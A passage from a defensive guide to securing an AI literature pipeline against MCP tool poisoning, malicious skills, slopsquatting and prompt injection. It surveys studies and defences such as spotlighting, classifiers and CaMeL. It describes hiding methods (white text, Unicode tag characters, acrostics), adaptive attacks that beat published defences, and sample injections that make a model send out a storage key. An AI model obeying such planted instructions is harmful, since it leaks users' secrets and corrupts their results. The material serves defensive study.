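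Known malicious models are rare. Pradhan and colleagues cite one scan that found 14 among 12,793 models and another that found 91 among about 760,000. Both are minimum counts, since the scanners will have missed some. A sensible rule for the nightly job is to accept safetensors files without repository code, and to load anything else only in a container with no credentials or network connection.

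### Tool servers

A tool server gives an agent new tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The description of each tool reaches the model as follows:

1. The client, the program that runs the agent, asks the server which tools it offers.
2. The server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of parameters for each tool.
3. The client adds all of this to the model's input.
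4. The model chooses a tool, the client sends the call, and the server's answer goes into the input too.

A tool description written by a stranger can influence the model even if the model never calls the tool. In an attack called tool poisoning, the description contains instructions for the model, such as to read a file of keys and pass its contents as a parameter. The server can also send a harmless description when the group approves it and a different one later. If the server runs on someone else's machine, no file on the group's side changes when the description does.

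Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. The registry doesn't record tool descriptions, so it can't show when they changed, but it does record each server's general description, packages and network address. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 41% had changed the meaning or destination of an entry without changing its identifiers and, more worryingly, 370 (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine migrations, but a user's client gets no notice of them and can't distinguish a migration from a takeover.

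Estimates of how many servers are vulnerable depend heavily on the detector. Kraishan scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for patterns that suggest a flaw, then checked a sample of the results by hand. In that sample, 17% of the command injection alerts were real, compared with 71% of the alerts for servers open to the network without authentication. Multiplying each type's raw rate by its share of real alerts reduced the estimated proportion of servers with a serious weakness from 11.1% to about 7.6%. Most of these servers had authentication switched off or accepted connections from anywhere.

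The same scan found no tool poisoning, but Kraishan's patterns would miss disguised instructions, so this result applies only to obvious ones. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) cites earlier research that found tool poisoning in 5.5% of servers. Different detectors probably explain much of the gap. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) examined suspicious descriptions by hand and found that four were demonstrations of the attack.

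*Exposed by Design* (2026) audited 414 running servers on the public internet in July 2026 and found 68 reportable vulnerabilities. Almost 92% of the servers lacked OAuth, a standard login protocol, though some may have used another form of authentication. Popularity is a poor guide to safety, because Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's GitHub stars and the number of problems in its code.

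The group can pin a server that runs on its own machine by installing an exact version from a lock file. Many setup guides instead use a command that fetches the newest version at every start, which is how McMahon's editor installed the poisoned LiteLLM. For a remote server, Kraishan recommends recording the host at first use and alerting the user if it changes. The client can also store a hash of the full tool list and stop if the list changes, so that a person can compare the old and new descriptions. These measures don't control what a remote server does with a request or writes in its answers, so the group should send it only data it would be willing to give the server's operator.

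### Skills

A skill is simpler to install than a tool server because it is just a folder containing an instruction file, `SKILL.md`, and sometimes scripts. The agent follows the instructions and runs the scripts with whatever access its session already has. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,309 skills from two marketplaces and found evidence that half could run shell commands, 31% could send data over the network, and 13% could access credentials.

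In at least one major agent, the `allowed-tools` field in a skill's header removes the confirmation prompt for the listed tools but does not block any others. Only 770 of the 6,061 skills with a readable header declared any tools, and 59% of those understated what the skill could do. Reviewers therefore have to read the skill's whole folder.

Published rates of malicious skills range from almost half to well under 1%, mainly because they count different things. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) report in *Context Matters* that the marketplaces' own scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) found at least one risky pattern in 26.1% of the skills it examined and rated 5.2% as likely malicious. These figures count pattern matches, which can include legitimate skills, since a backup tool can match the same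 pattern as one that steals data.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, screened the code and text of 98,380 skills and ran the 4,287 suspicious ones in containers with fake credentials. Manual review confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the total, and one actor had produced more than half of those. The true number is probably higher, because the screening could miss an attack and each run lasted at most 60 seconds.

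Holzbauer and colleagues compared flagged skills with the GitHub projects around them. Only 15 of the 2,887 flagged skill-repository pairs still looked suspicious. This suggests many false alarms, although an attacker can build a convincing project around a malicious skill. They also found seven abandoned repositories whose names an attacker could take over, as in the npm flaw of October 2026. Marketplaces still listed 121 skills from these repositories, one with over 1,000 installations.

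A clean scan is weak evidence that a skill is safe. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared three scanners on 61,990 ClawHub skills, and at least two of them disagreed on 38%. One reason, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), is that scanners inspect different things, so one built to recognise malicious programs may be of little use on a page of English instructions. Xiong and Zhang also had two people review 180 skills, and the scanners flagged between 22% and 61% of the skills the reviewers thought needed a closer look. These figures don't measure how many attacks the scanners miss, because the reviewers were not judging malice and the skills came from a pool of only 276.

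An instruction to install a prerequisite is a warning sign that is easy to check by eye. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, and 86% of them told the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. A group that reviewed every installation command in a skill would have had a good chance of stopping these attacks, but a few large campaigns produced most of the collection, so future attacks may look different. After the review, the group should copy the skill's folder into its own repository, where any later change needs a pull request, and should not let the agent fetch skills by itself.

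### Package names that models invent

A model that writes code sometimes imports a package that doesn't exist. If an attacker registers the invented name, the next person or agent to follow the suggestion installs the attacker's code. This is called slopsquatting, after typosquatting, in which attackers register misspelled names.

Spracklen and colleagues measured how often 16 models from 2023 and 2024 invented package names. They gave the models about 40,000 programming questions, some from Stack Overflow and some written by a model, and generated 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. They compared the package names with lists from PyPI and npm. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named, and open models invented 21.7%. *PackMonitor* (2026) gives the overall figure as 19.7%, with 205,474 different invented names.

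Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2. The models invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they named. The open-weight model was no longer much worse than the others, but the best model did no better than the best one in the earlier study.

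These rates come from a corrected version of the paper. Earlier versions used old package lists and counted some correct code as wrong, because a package's import name can differ from its registry name. For example, in Python, `import yaml` loads the PyYAML package. Checking every name against the live registries lowered the rates by about a fifth.

The five models had 104 invented package names in common, so an attacker could reach users of several providers by registering one name. Few people seem to have tried this so far. Of 2,282 invented names, someone registered 25 within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public during that time. This had no detectable effect on registrations, but the study could have detected only a large effect. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which registries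 had hosted malware before removing it.

For Python, between 3.9% and 5.9% of answers contained at least one invented name. At those rates, the nightly agent would name a nonexistent package on 14 to 21 nights a year if it wrote one new script a night. The real number is probably lower, since the job needs mostly the same packages every night. The models are also older than today's best, and Churilov didn't let them look anything up.

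*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, and found that giving them retrieved package information cut the package hallucination rate for Python from 24.7% to 11.5%. PackMonitor prevents the model from producing a package name that isn't on a list of real packages. Neither defense catches an invented name that an attacker has already registered, because it then belongs to a real package.

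### When the agent installs packages itself

The safest arrangement is to install all packages from the lock file before the agent starts and to give its container no access to a package registry. An invented package name then only causes an error. This also prevents instructions on a web page from causing the agent to install a malicious package.

If the analysis really does need other packages, the agent can write each request to a file. A script outside the container then decides what to do:

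1. If the package is on the group's approved list, the script installs the version and hash in the lock file.
2. If it isn't, the script looks it up in the registry and an advisory database. It rejects a name that doesn't exist, has a malware record or first appeared less than, say, 90 days ago.
3. If the name passes, the script selects a version older than the cooldown and saves the request for a person to review. The night's run continues without the package.

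The age limit catches an attacker who has just registered an invented name, but not one who registered it last year. A person should therefore still approve every new name, after checking that the package has a real project behind it and does what the agent needs it to do.

Putting these rules in the agent's prompt or in pip's settings would not enforce them, because an agent with a shell can give pip the address of another registry, or download a file and run it without pip. The container therefore needs egress control, meaning limits on which outside addresses it may contact, so that the script is the only way to get a package in.

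## Cleaning untrusted documents and hardening the model

Blocking access to a package registry limits what an injected instruction can do, but the instruction still reaches the model. A group should decide how much effort to spend on catching these instructions earlier based partly on how many documents contain them.

### How often documents carry instructions

Very few pages on the open web contain prompt injections. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. Tutorials and news articles quote the same phrases, so two reviewers sorted the matches into groups and judged whether the text was addressed to a model. Of the 27,860 matches, 12,075 were injections, on 9,676 pages.

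That is about one page in 124,000. If the nightly job fetched 500 random web pages a night, it would fetch one or two such pages a year. The true rate is higher, because the search could miss injections in unfamiliar wording or other languages, and a site can show an injection only to AI agents.

Two services that index internet servers brought the total to 15,387 injections. The table counts these injections by aim, and the counts overlap because one injection can have several aims.

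| Aim | Injections | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model's output | 8,894 | Return random numbers or endless text |
| Prevent reuse of the content | 4,093 | Don't train on this page or repeat personal details |
| Expose AI bots | 3,096 | Include a certain word in the reply |
| Replace the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | Do something unrelated |
| Promote a person, product or source | 1,521 | Praise it, or cite it as the authority |
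| Steal data | 13 | Reveal the system prompt or a secret |

Many of these come from site owners who want to keep out scrapers, including ones like the nightly job. The promotional ones are more worrying for a group that follows a literature, because 542 of them were written to make models cite a particular source, though those came from only two hosts.

Google scanned several snapshots of the same archive and found mostly pranks, search-engine promotion and attempts to deter AI agents. The malicious cases were crude, but their number rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

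Nobody has a comparable rate for scientific papers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) reports hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 18 papers on the preprint server arXiv and none on four other servers. Lin used a search engine to look for a few known phrases in July 2025, after a report in the newspaper *Nikkei Asia*. Most of the instructions asked for a positive review or a recommendation to accept. Three went further and listed strengths to praise and trivial faults to mention. Other authors may have removed such text before posting their papers, so 18 is a minimum.

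Some people defended the hidden instructions as a trap for reviewers who use AI against the rules. Lin doubts this because every instruction favoured the author. Lin also found that the instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked the model for criticism, so a specific request may offer some protection.

Conference organisers, as well as authors, sometimes hide instructions in papers. The organisers of ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, put one in every submitted PDF to catch reviewers who used AI after agreeing not to. The instruction was to include two phrases, drawn at random from a list of 170,000, in the review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this exposed 795 reviews. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. According to The Transmitter,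 the organisers of NeurIPS, another large conference, have also hidden prompts in papers.

### One PDF on its way to the model

Suppose one of the nightly job's 500 documents is a PDF whose author has planted instructions in several places. A PDF page is a list of drawing commands that place characters at set coordinates in a set font, size and colour. A text extractor collects the characters and mostly ignores their appearance, so white text, microscopic text and text beyond the edge of the page end up in the extracted text. A font can also display one letter while the file records another, which makes the extracted words differ from the ones a person sees.

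Optical character recognition (OCR) works from an image of the page, so it finds roughly what a person would see. It drops the white text but reads words inside figures, which an extractor leaves out.

| Where the instruction is | Text extraction | OCR | Another way to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, tiny or off-page text | Keeps it | Usually drops it | Filter by colour, size and position |
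| Metadata, such as the title field | Drops it unless the pipeline copies the field | Drops it | Take the title from the preprint server's public record |
| Invisible Unicode characters | Often keeps them | Drops them | Delete them by character code |
| Text inside an image | Drops it | Keeps it | Leave out the figures |
| An ordinary visible sentence | Keeps it | Keeps it | None |

Unicode includes some characters that have no visible shape. One block of "tag" characters mirrors the basic Latin alphabet, so an attacker can use it to write an invisible sentence. The model still receives these characters as tokens and may be able to read them. Standard Unicode normalisation leaves them in place, so the cleaning script has to delete them explicitly. It can't safely delete every invisible character, because Persian and several Indian scripts use some of them to control how letters join.

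A stricter method is to run both extraction and OCR and keep only the passages that appear in both results. This removes hidden text, which appears only in the extraction, and image text, which appears only in the OCR. Lin recommends that journals use a similar comparison to detect hidden prompts. *ChatGPT* (2025), a paper on prompt injection in peer review, notes that such a check depends on OCR quality and is expensive at scale. OCR also misreads equations and tables, so the comparison must tolerate small differences.

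Hidden text can be harmless. Many scanned papers consist of page images with the recognised words stored as invisible text on top, so a filter that deleted all invisible text would delete the paper's entire text. It is safer to set unusual files aside for someone to inspect.

That inspection has to happen before the pipeline converts a PDF to plain text, because afterwards a detector can judge only the words. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) point out in *CrackedPDFs* that the conversion discards the coordinates, colours and fonts that would have shown that a sentence was hidden.

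Web pages are easier to clean. Slightly more than half of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected were in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends with a page. A script that saves only the page never passes these to the model. Many others were in comments and metadata. When the researchers loaded the pages that had injections in ordinary HTML elements, a visitor could see only 236 of those injections, although another 1,583 had disappeared by then. Removing everything invisible would therefore stop most of the injections now on the web. It would be less effective against an attacker who expected the pipeline to remove hidden text.

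Converting pages to plain text without cleaning them is the worst choice. Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise 100 web pages. Each page contained a different injection and was given to the models in four formats, for 5,200 runs in total. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs on plain text, 1.1% on HTML, 1.1% on a structured snapshot of the rendered page, and 0.2% on the raw server response. Small models followed it in 8% of their plain-text runs.

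The researchers' explanation is that HTML shows the model that the text was hidden. However, 20% of the HTML runs and 26% of the raw-file runs failed because the files were so long, which left the model fewer chances to follow the injection. The snapshots are a fairer comparison because only 3.5% of those runs failed, though some snapshots may have left out the hidden text. In six runs, the model warned about the injection and followed it anyway.

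None of this removes an instruction written as a visible sentence in the discussion section. Its font, colour and position match the surrounding text, so the software would have to judge its meaning. Papers also contain many legitimate instructions, including laboratory protocols, installation steps and prompts printed in appendices. An attacker may not even need an instruction, since a false statement about which package the analysis needs could be enough.

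Blocking known phrases doesn't solve this either. David C warns against it because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. It also blocks harmless documents. Most matches in Google's first searches were research papers and articles about prompt injection, so a group that studies AI security would lose the papers most relevant to its work.

### Marking and separating untrusted text

Some instructions will get through, so the model has to recognise the document as material to work on. Spotlighting, a technique from researchers at Microsoft, changes how the untrusted text looks to the model. Its simplest version, delimiting, puts a marker before and after the document. Datamarking puts a symbol between the document's words. Encoding converts the whole document into another notation, such as Base64, which the model must decode as it reads. In each version, the prompt tells the model not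 to follow instructions in text presented this way.

Delimiting is the easiest to defeat, because an attacker who knows the closing marker can write it into the document and continue as if outside it. The script can prevent this by generating a random marker for each run. Datamarking has no closing marker to imitate. Encoding distinguishes the document from the instructions most clearly, but it lengthens the input, and weaker models make mistakes when decoding it. All three still depend on the model following one instruction and ignoring another.

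StruQ, short for structured queries, has the application send its instruction and the data separately. A small program deletes any reserved separators from the data, then uses those separators to join the two parts. The developer also fine-tunes the model on examples in which the data contains an instruction and the correct answer ignores it. The interface resembles a parameterised query, but it relies on the model having learned to treat the two parts differently. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, say that developers must repeat such training whenever they update the underlying model.

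OpenAI's instruction hierarchy extends the idea to several ranks. The developer's system message outranks the user's messages, which outrank text from tools. Training includes examples in which instructions of different ranks conflict, and the model learns to answer as if the lower-ranked instruction were absent.

A group that rents a model can't train it this way, but it can use the roles that the provider trained the model to distinguish. The summarising script should put its instruction in the system or user message and pass the paper as a tool result. This protection is limited because Ye and colleagues found that a text's wording can affect the model more than its role marker does.

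### Classifiers that flag injections

A classifier is a separate, usually small model that reads a text and scores how likely it is to contain an injection. The pipeline sets aside any text above a chosen score. The classifier works with any main model, and the group can run it on its own machine.

Thienpreecha and Subramanian tested PromptGuard, a classifier from Meta, on text from 2,919 PDFs, a third of which contained hidden instructions. It caught only 25% of the attacked files and, judging by its other scores, also flagged about 2% of the harmless ones. At that rate, the nightly job would produce about ten false alarms per run, and real injections are so rare that almost every alert would be false.

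The researchers' own detector also used the structure of the PDF. It caught 971 of 973 attacked files and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless ones. Nearly all the false alarms were on controls derived from the same documents as the attacked files, so ordinary papers might cause fewer. But every file was an artificial one-page document, and the same program hid all the instructions. One hiding method was an acrostic, which spells the message through the arrangement of the text. When the researchers left acrostics out of the training data, the detector did worse than chance at telling an attacked file from its harmless version.

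A simple word-counting model got a perfect score on the same test. It had learned to recognise markers that the program generating the attacks added to each one. A real attacker would have no reason to include these markers.

### Parsing results into fixed fields

Instead of looking for bad text, a pipeline can pass on only the data it needs. Yu and colleagues do this for agents that call tools:

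1. Before the agent calls a tool, the model states what data it expects, in what format, and within what limits. An age, for example, might have to be a number from 0 to 120.
2. The tool returns its result, which may contain much more.
3. A model extracts only the values that fit the description.
4. The agent receives those values and never sees the rest.

When a task needs a long passage, such as the body of an email, Yu and colleagues show the passage to a model and check whether it tries to call a tool. If it does, they ask the model to delete the words that caused the call. This can catch a command to send a file but not one to write a flattering summary, which needs no tool call.

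In the nightly job, the summariser could return each paper's year, sample size, method (from a fixed list) and main result with its margin of error. Ordinary code should check the format, because the injection can also manipulate a model that does the checking. Alhindi's invoice test worked this way, and the hidden note reached none of the agents.

A whole number can't carry an instruction to the agent that reads it. The injection can still make the summariser report the wrong number, and the check will accept any value within the limits. If the group adds a free-text field for the paper's main finding, that field can carry an instruction to the agent.

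### What AgentDojo measures

Researchers often test such defences with AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark. It gives an agent 97 everyday tasks in four simulated settings (banking, the chat service Slack, travel and office work) and plants injections in the results that the agent's tools return. It checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's.

These checks produce three measures. Benign utility is the share of tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it, and utility under attack is the share it completes despite an injection. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. A defence needs good scores on both usefulness and security, since an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but completes no tasks.

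Yu and colleagues combine the measures by dividing the attack success rate by utility under attack. They tested three open-weight models against three fixed attacks. With parsing and the tool-call check together, between 0.2 and 1 attacks succeeded for every 100 completed tasks, compared with 3 to 6 for an older defence that lets the agent use only the tools its task requires.

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack success rate of 0% on the benchmark, with 76% of tasks completed under attack. When the agent is about to act on a tool's result, the system repeats the step with instruction-like text removed from that result. If the agent no longer proposes the action, the removed text probably caused it, so the agent continues with the cleaned version. This method requires extra model calls and has a false alarm rate of 2% to 5%.

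These scores are of little use for judging the security of a literature pipeline. AgentDojo counts an attack as successful only if the agent takes a forbidden action or leaks data, so an attack that biased the summary of a paper would not count.

### What developers report for 2026 models

The leading developers now train their models against automated attackers. In a test of indirect injection against the older GPT-5.1, OpenAI found that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI then used this approach to train later models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the share of indirect attacks resisted rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the corresponding failure rate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

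Anthropic's system cards separate the results by setting and number of attempts. The table combines OpenAI's figures with Anthropic's as VentureBeat and Digital Applied (2026) report them.

| Model | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect attacks by GPT-Red | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect attacks by GPT-Red | 0.21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% |
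| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |

The rows for Opus 4.6 show why a single rate for a model can mislead. The model resisted every attack in one setting and usually failed in another. In the graphical interface, if each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed. The actual figure of 78.6% suggests that nearly every attempt failed in some scenarios, while attacks succeeded quickly in others.

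OpenAI trained Astra against the same kind of attacker it used in the test, so 0.21% may be too low an estimate for other kinds of attack. Outside benchmarks provide a partial check. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the best result so far on an injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan.

The ICML test, run only months before these system cards, was much less reassuring about documents. Most leading models followed a hidden instruction in a paper more than 80% of the time. The instruction, to include two phrases in a review the model was already writing, was harmless and fitted the task. Training against theft and sabotage may do little to stop a model from following a hidden instruction to emphasise one result in a summary and leave out another.

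### Attackers who adapt

The attacks in a fixed test set usually predate the defence being tested, but a real attacker can study the defence first. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) describes how this works for AI reviewers. The attacker hides an instruction in a paper and has a substitute AI reviewer score it. Another model reads the review and rewrites the instruction, and the cycle repeats until the paper gets the top score. Someone targeting the nightly job could do this with the same commercial model and a guess at the group's prompt, without seeing the job's output.

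In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, including spotlighting, StruQ and PromptGuard, with attacks adapted to each one. They used automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero.

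Such a gap can arise when a defence learns the wording of known attacks, as the word-counting model did with its markers. Fixed tests also become too easy. OpenAI dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models scored almost perfectly on them, yet GPT-Red still succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in almost 4% of attempts. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* argues that weak attacks reveal little about how susceptible a system is.

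Adaptive tests can overstate the risk. They assume an attacker with time, skill and feedback, but 54 templates account for 95% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found. The 2025 study also predates the models in the table, which were trained against adaptive attackers. A fixed test is therefore a reasonable guide to the crude injections a scraper encounters by chance, but a group with data worth stealing needs the results of adaptive tests.

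### Whether training can make injection rare enough

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects training, marking and detection to lower the risk of prompt injection without removing it, and he advises distrusting any product that claims to "stop" it. He writes that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

The laboratories' case for training rests on their results. OpenAI's measured failure rate fell to about one eighteenth between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that training Gemini on realistic injections lowered the attack success rate without significantly reducing its performance on normal tasks. An automated attacker can also keep supplying new attacks to train on. But not all the developers expect training to be a complete solution. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach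 to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

These positions are compatible if "rare" refers to an average over many attacks. If failures were random, a rate of 0.21% would give each malicious document a small chance of success, though the risk would still add up over many documents. But the average is a poor guide to the chances of an attacker who can search for wording that works on most runs. The results for Opus 4.6 and the 12 broken defences suggest that such searches have often succeeded, and no published result yet shows that they fail against the newest models in every setting.

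Cleaning, fixed fields and a well-trained model are probably enough for the nightly job's summariser if someone checks important findings against the original papers. The analysis agent can reach unpublished data and run code, so it needs limits that still hold after the model has followed an attacker's instructions.

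## Designing the pipeline to contain a hijacked model

Once an injection succeeds, the damage depends on what the hijacked model can access. A group can prepare by listing the tools the model can call, the files it can open and the addresses it can contact at each step of the pipeline, then considering how an attacker could use them.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues think a general-purpose agent is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while both the agent and its defences rely on current language models. They propose limiting what agents can do, on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

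### Separating reading from acting

The simplest design gives no tools to the model that reads documents. The nightly job's summariser already works this way, but its summaries can still carry an instruction to the analysis agent, which has tools.

A fixed plan also protects the agent. The model sees only the group's request and writes a list of tool calls, which ordinary software then carries out. The documents arrive after the plan is complete, so they can't add a call. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user wants an assistant to email today's schedule to a boss, and the plan is to read the calendar and then send the email. An injection in a calendar entry can't change the recipient, but it can rewrite the message.

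The plan has to set the details of each call in advance, not only the tools. If an agent commits to using the commands for finding and moving files but chooses the files later, an injection could still make it search for sensitive files and copy them to a public network drive.

In the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model plans and calls tools but never sees the documents. A quarantined model reads the documents but has no tools. It can return either a value that ordinary code checks, such as a number or a choice from a fixed list, or longer text, which the software stores in a variable. The privileged model can pass that variable to a tool by name, for example as the body of an email, without reading its contents.

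Each document should get its own call to the quarantined model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a search for invoices in which a separate model reads each file and answers only yes or no. A malicious file can make the model count it as an invoice, but it can't change the answer for any other file. If the nightly job's summariser handled papers in batches of 20, one hostile paper could change the output for the other 19.

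The analysis agent can work without seeing the documents because the papers yield the same fields every night. It can write its script from a description of the table, and a container can run the script on the real values. But the agent can't notice from the results that it misread a column. Sending it the full error messages would let document text back in, since a Python error often quotes the value that caused it, so the launcher can return just the error type and line number.

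### How CaMeL tracks data

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, builds on the dual LLM pattern by recording where each value came from. It comes from Google DeepMind. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress". It works as follows:

1. The privileged model reads the request and the tool descriptions, and writes a Python program for the task.
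2. An interpreter runs the program. It makes the tool calls and passes text to the quarantined model where the program says to.
3. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and its permitted readers, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. A value made from several others gets all their sources, but only the readers whom all of them permit.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a Python function that examines the call, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

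Suppose the group still keeps its storage key in a settings file, together with the project's name and description. It asks the agent to write to authors who offer their data on request. For one paper, the privileged model writes this program:

```
paper    = read_file("paper_217.txt")
settings = read_file("project_settings.txt")
contact  = quarantined_model("Find the address for data requests", paper)
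message  = quarantined_model("Write a data request for this project", paper, settings)
send_email(to=contact, body=message)
```

Paper 217 contains a hidden sentence that asks AI assistants to send the storage key to an outside address. The quarantined model obeys. It returns the attacker's address as the contact and puts the key in the message. When the program reaches its last line, the values have these labels:

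| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `paper` | Paper 217 | Anyone |
| `settings` | Settings file | The group |
| `contact` | Paper 217 | Anyone |
| `message` | Paper 217, settings file | The group |

The policy for `send_email` requires every recipient to be a permitted reader of the body. The attacker's address doesn't belong to the group, so the interpreter denies the call without having to recognise the injection or find the key in the message. If the quarantined model had written the key backwards to evade a secret scanner, the labels would have been the same and the interpreter would still have denied the call.

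The policy would also have blocked a legitimate message, because the label covers everything derived from the settings file, even text that doesn't contain the key. The group can avoid this by moving the project description to a public file, so that the program never has to open the settings. The group also has to label its files correctly, because if someone marked the settings file as public, the email would go out.

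### What the labels miss

If paper 217 instead contains an instruction for the quarantined model to report that a drug halved mortality, CaMeL lets the false finding into the report. The label correctly gives paper 217 as the source, and the policy allows anyone to read it. The label does help a person who doubts the finding, because it identifies the paper to check.

A document can also influence which of the program's existing steps run. If the program emails the group whenever a paper reports a large effect, a false number can trigger the email. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. The attacker can choose between actions the program already contains but can't add a new one.

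Tasks that require an agent to follow a document's instructions are harder to protect. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a test of CaMeL with its policy checks turned off, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The agent wrote a program that read the file and called whichever tool each instruction required. The program never changed, but it carried out the attacker's instructions. In the same tests, 138 of 141 attacks in another category succeeded against one model without the checks. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

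CaMeL's original evaluation recorded two successful injections. In one, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a document's instructions. The other counted as a success only because the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word and the benchmark searched its answer for the attacker's text. *The LLMbda Calculus* finds that four independent systems fail on cases like these, and attributes this to a general limit of data tracking. A literature pipeline seldom has to follow instructions in a document, but it would if the group asked an agent to reproduce a paper's analysis by following the installation steps in its appendix. That task should run on a machine with no private data.

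### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL protects one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each running CaMeL: an orchestrator, an agent that reads a database, and an agent that sends messages. They asked the team to send a summary of all job applicants to Julie on Slack. They had hidden an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

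The first two agents handled the text correctly, storing it in variables that their planning models never read. The orchestrator's program then pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user and added an email addressed to the attacker.

The researchers solve this by giving each agent separate inputs for instructions and data. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. They tested 949 attacks on each of five models. The average success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and zero with the new rule.

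GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks even without CaMeL, but the researchers warn that this may reflect the attacks in the benchmark. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often an attacker who adapts would succeed. Every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents did so by passing from one agent's data into another's instructions, which is more informative than the rates.

### What CaMeL costs

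Peters-Gill and colleagues also tested the agents on 112 ordinary tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which one agent delegates work to four specialists. The five models' average completion rate was 21.6 percentage points lower with CaMeL than without it. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop was 13.4 points. The researchers had set no policies, so these drops reflect only the effect of planning without seeing the data. Policies that deny calls would lower completion rates further.

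Planning is difficult because the model must write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any. The benchmark's tool descriptions didn't say what the output would look like, so the researchers had to add that to each one. A group that adopts CaMeL would have to do the same, but only once per tool.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a larger gap on AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 tasks when nobody was attacking it. The two other systems in the comparison completed 59 each. The researchers ran CaMeL's released code through an adapter, which may have caused it to fail some tasks.

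CaMeL can also greatly increase a model's output. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted it to agents that operate a desktop computer and tested it on 17 tasks. Output tokens rose from about 13,000 to 456,000 because the planning model had to write long programs that covered everything that might appear on the screen. The model calls for the whole test cost only $5.40, so for a small group, the tasks an agent can no longer complete matter more than the cost.

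A person can approve a tool call that CaMeL's policy has denied, but if nobody is there during an overnight run, the task fails. Before relying on CaMeL, a group should therefore run it on several nights' worth of harmless documents and count how often it blocks legitimate work.

### Systems that restrict the agent less

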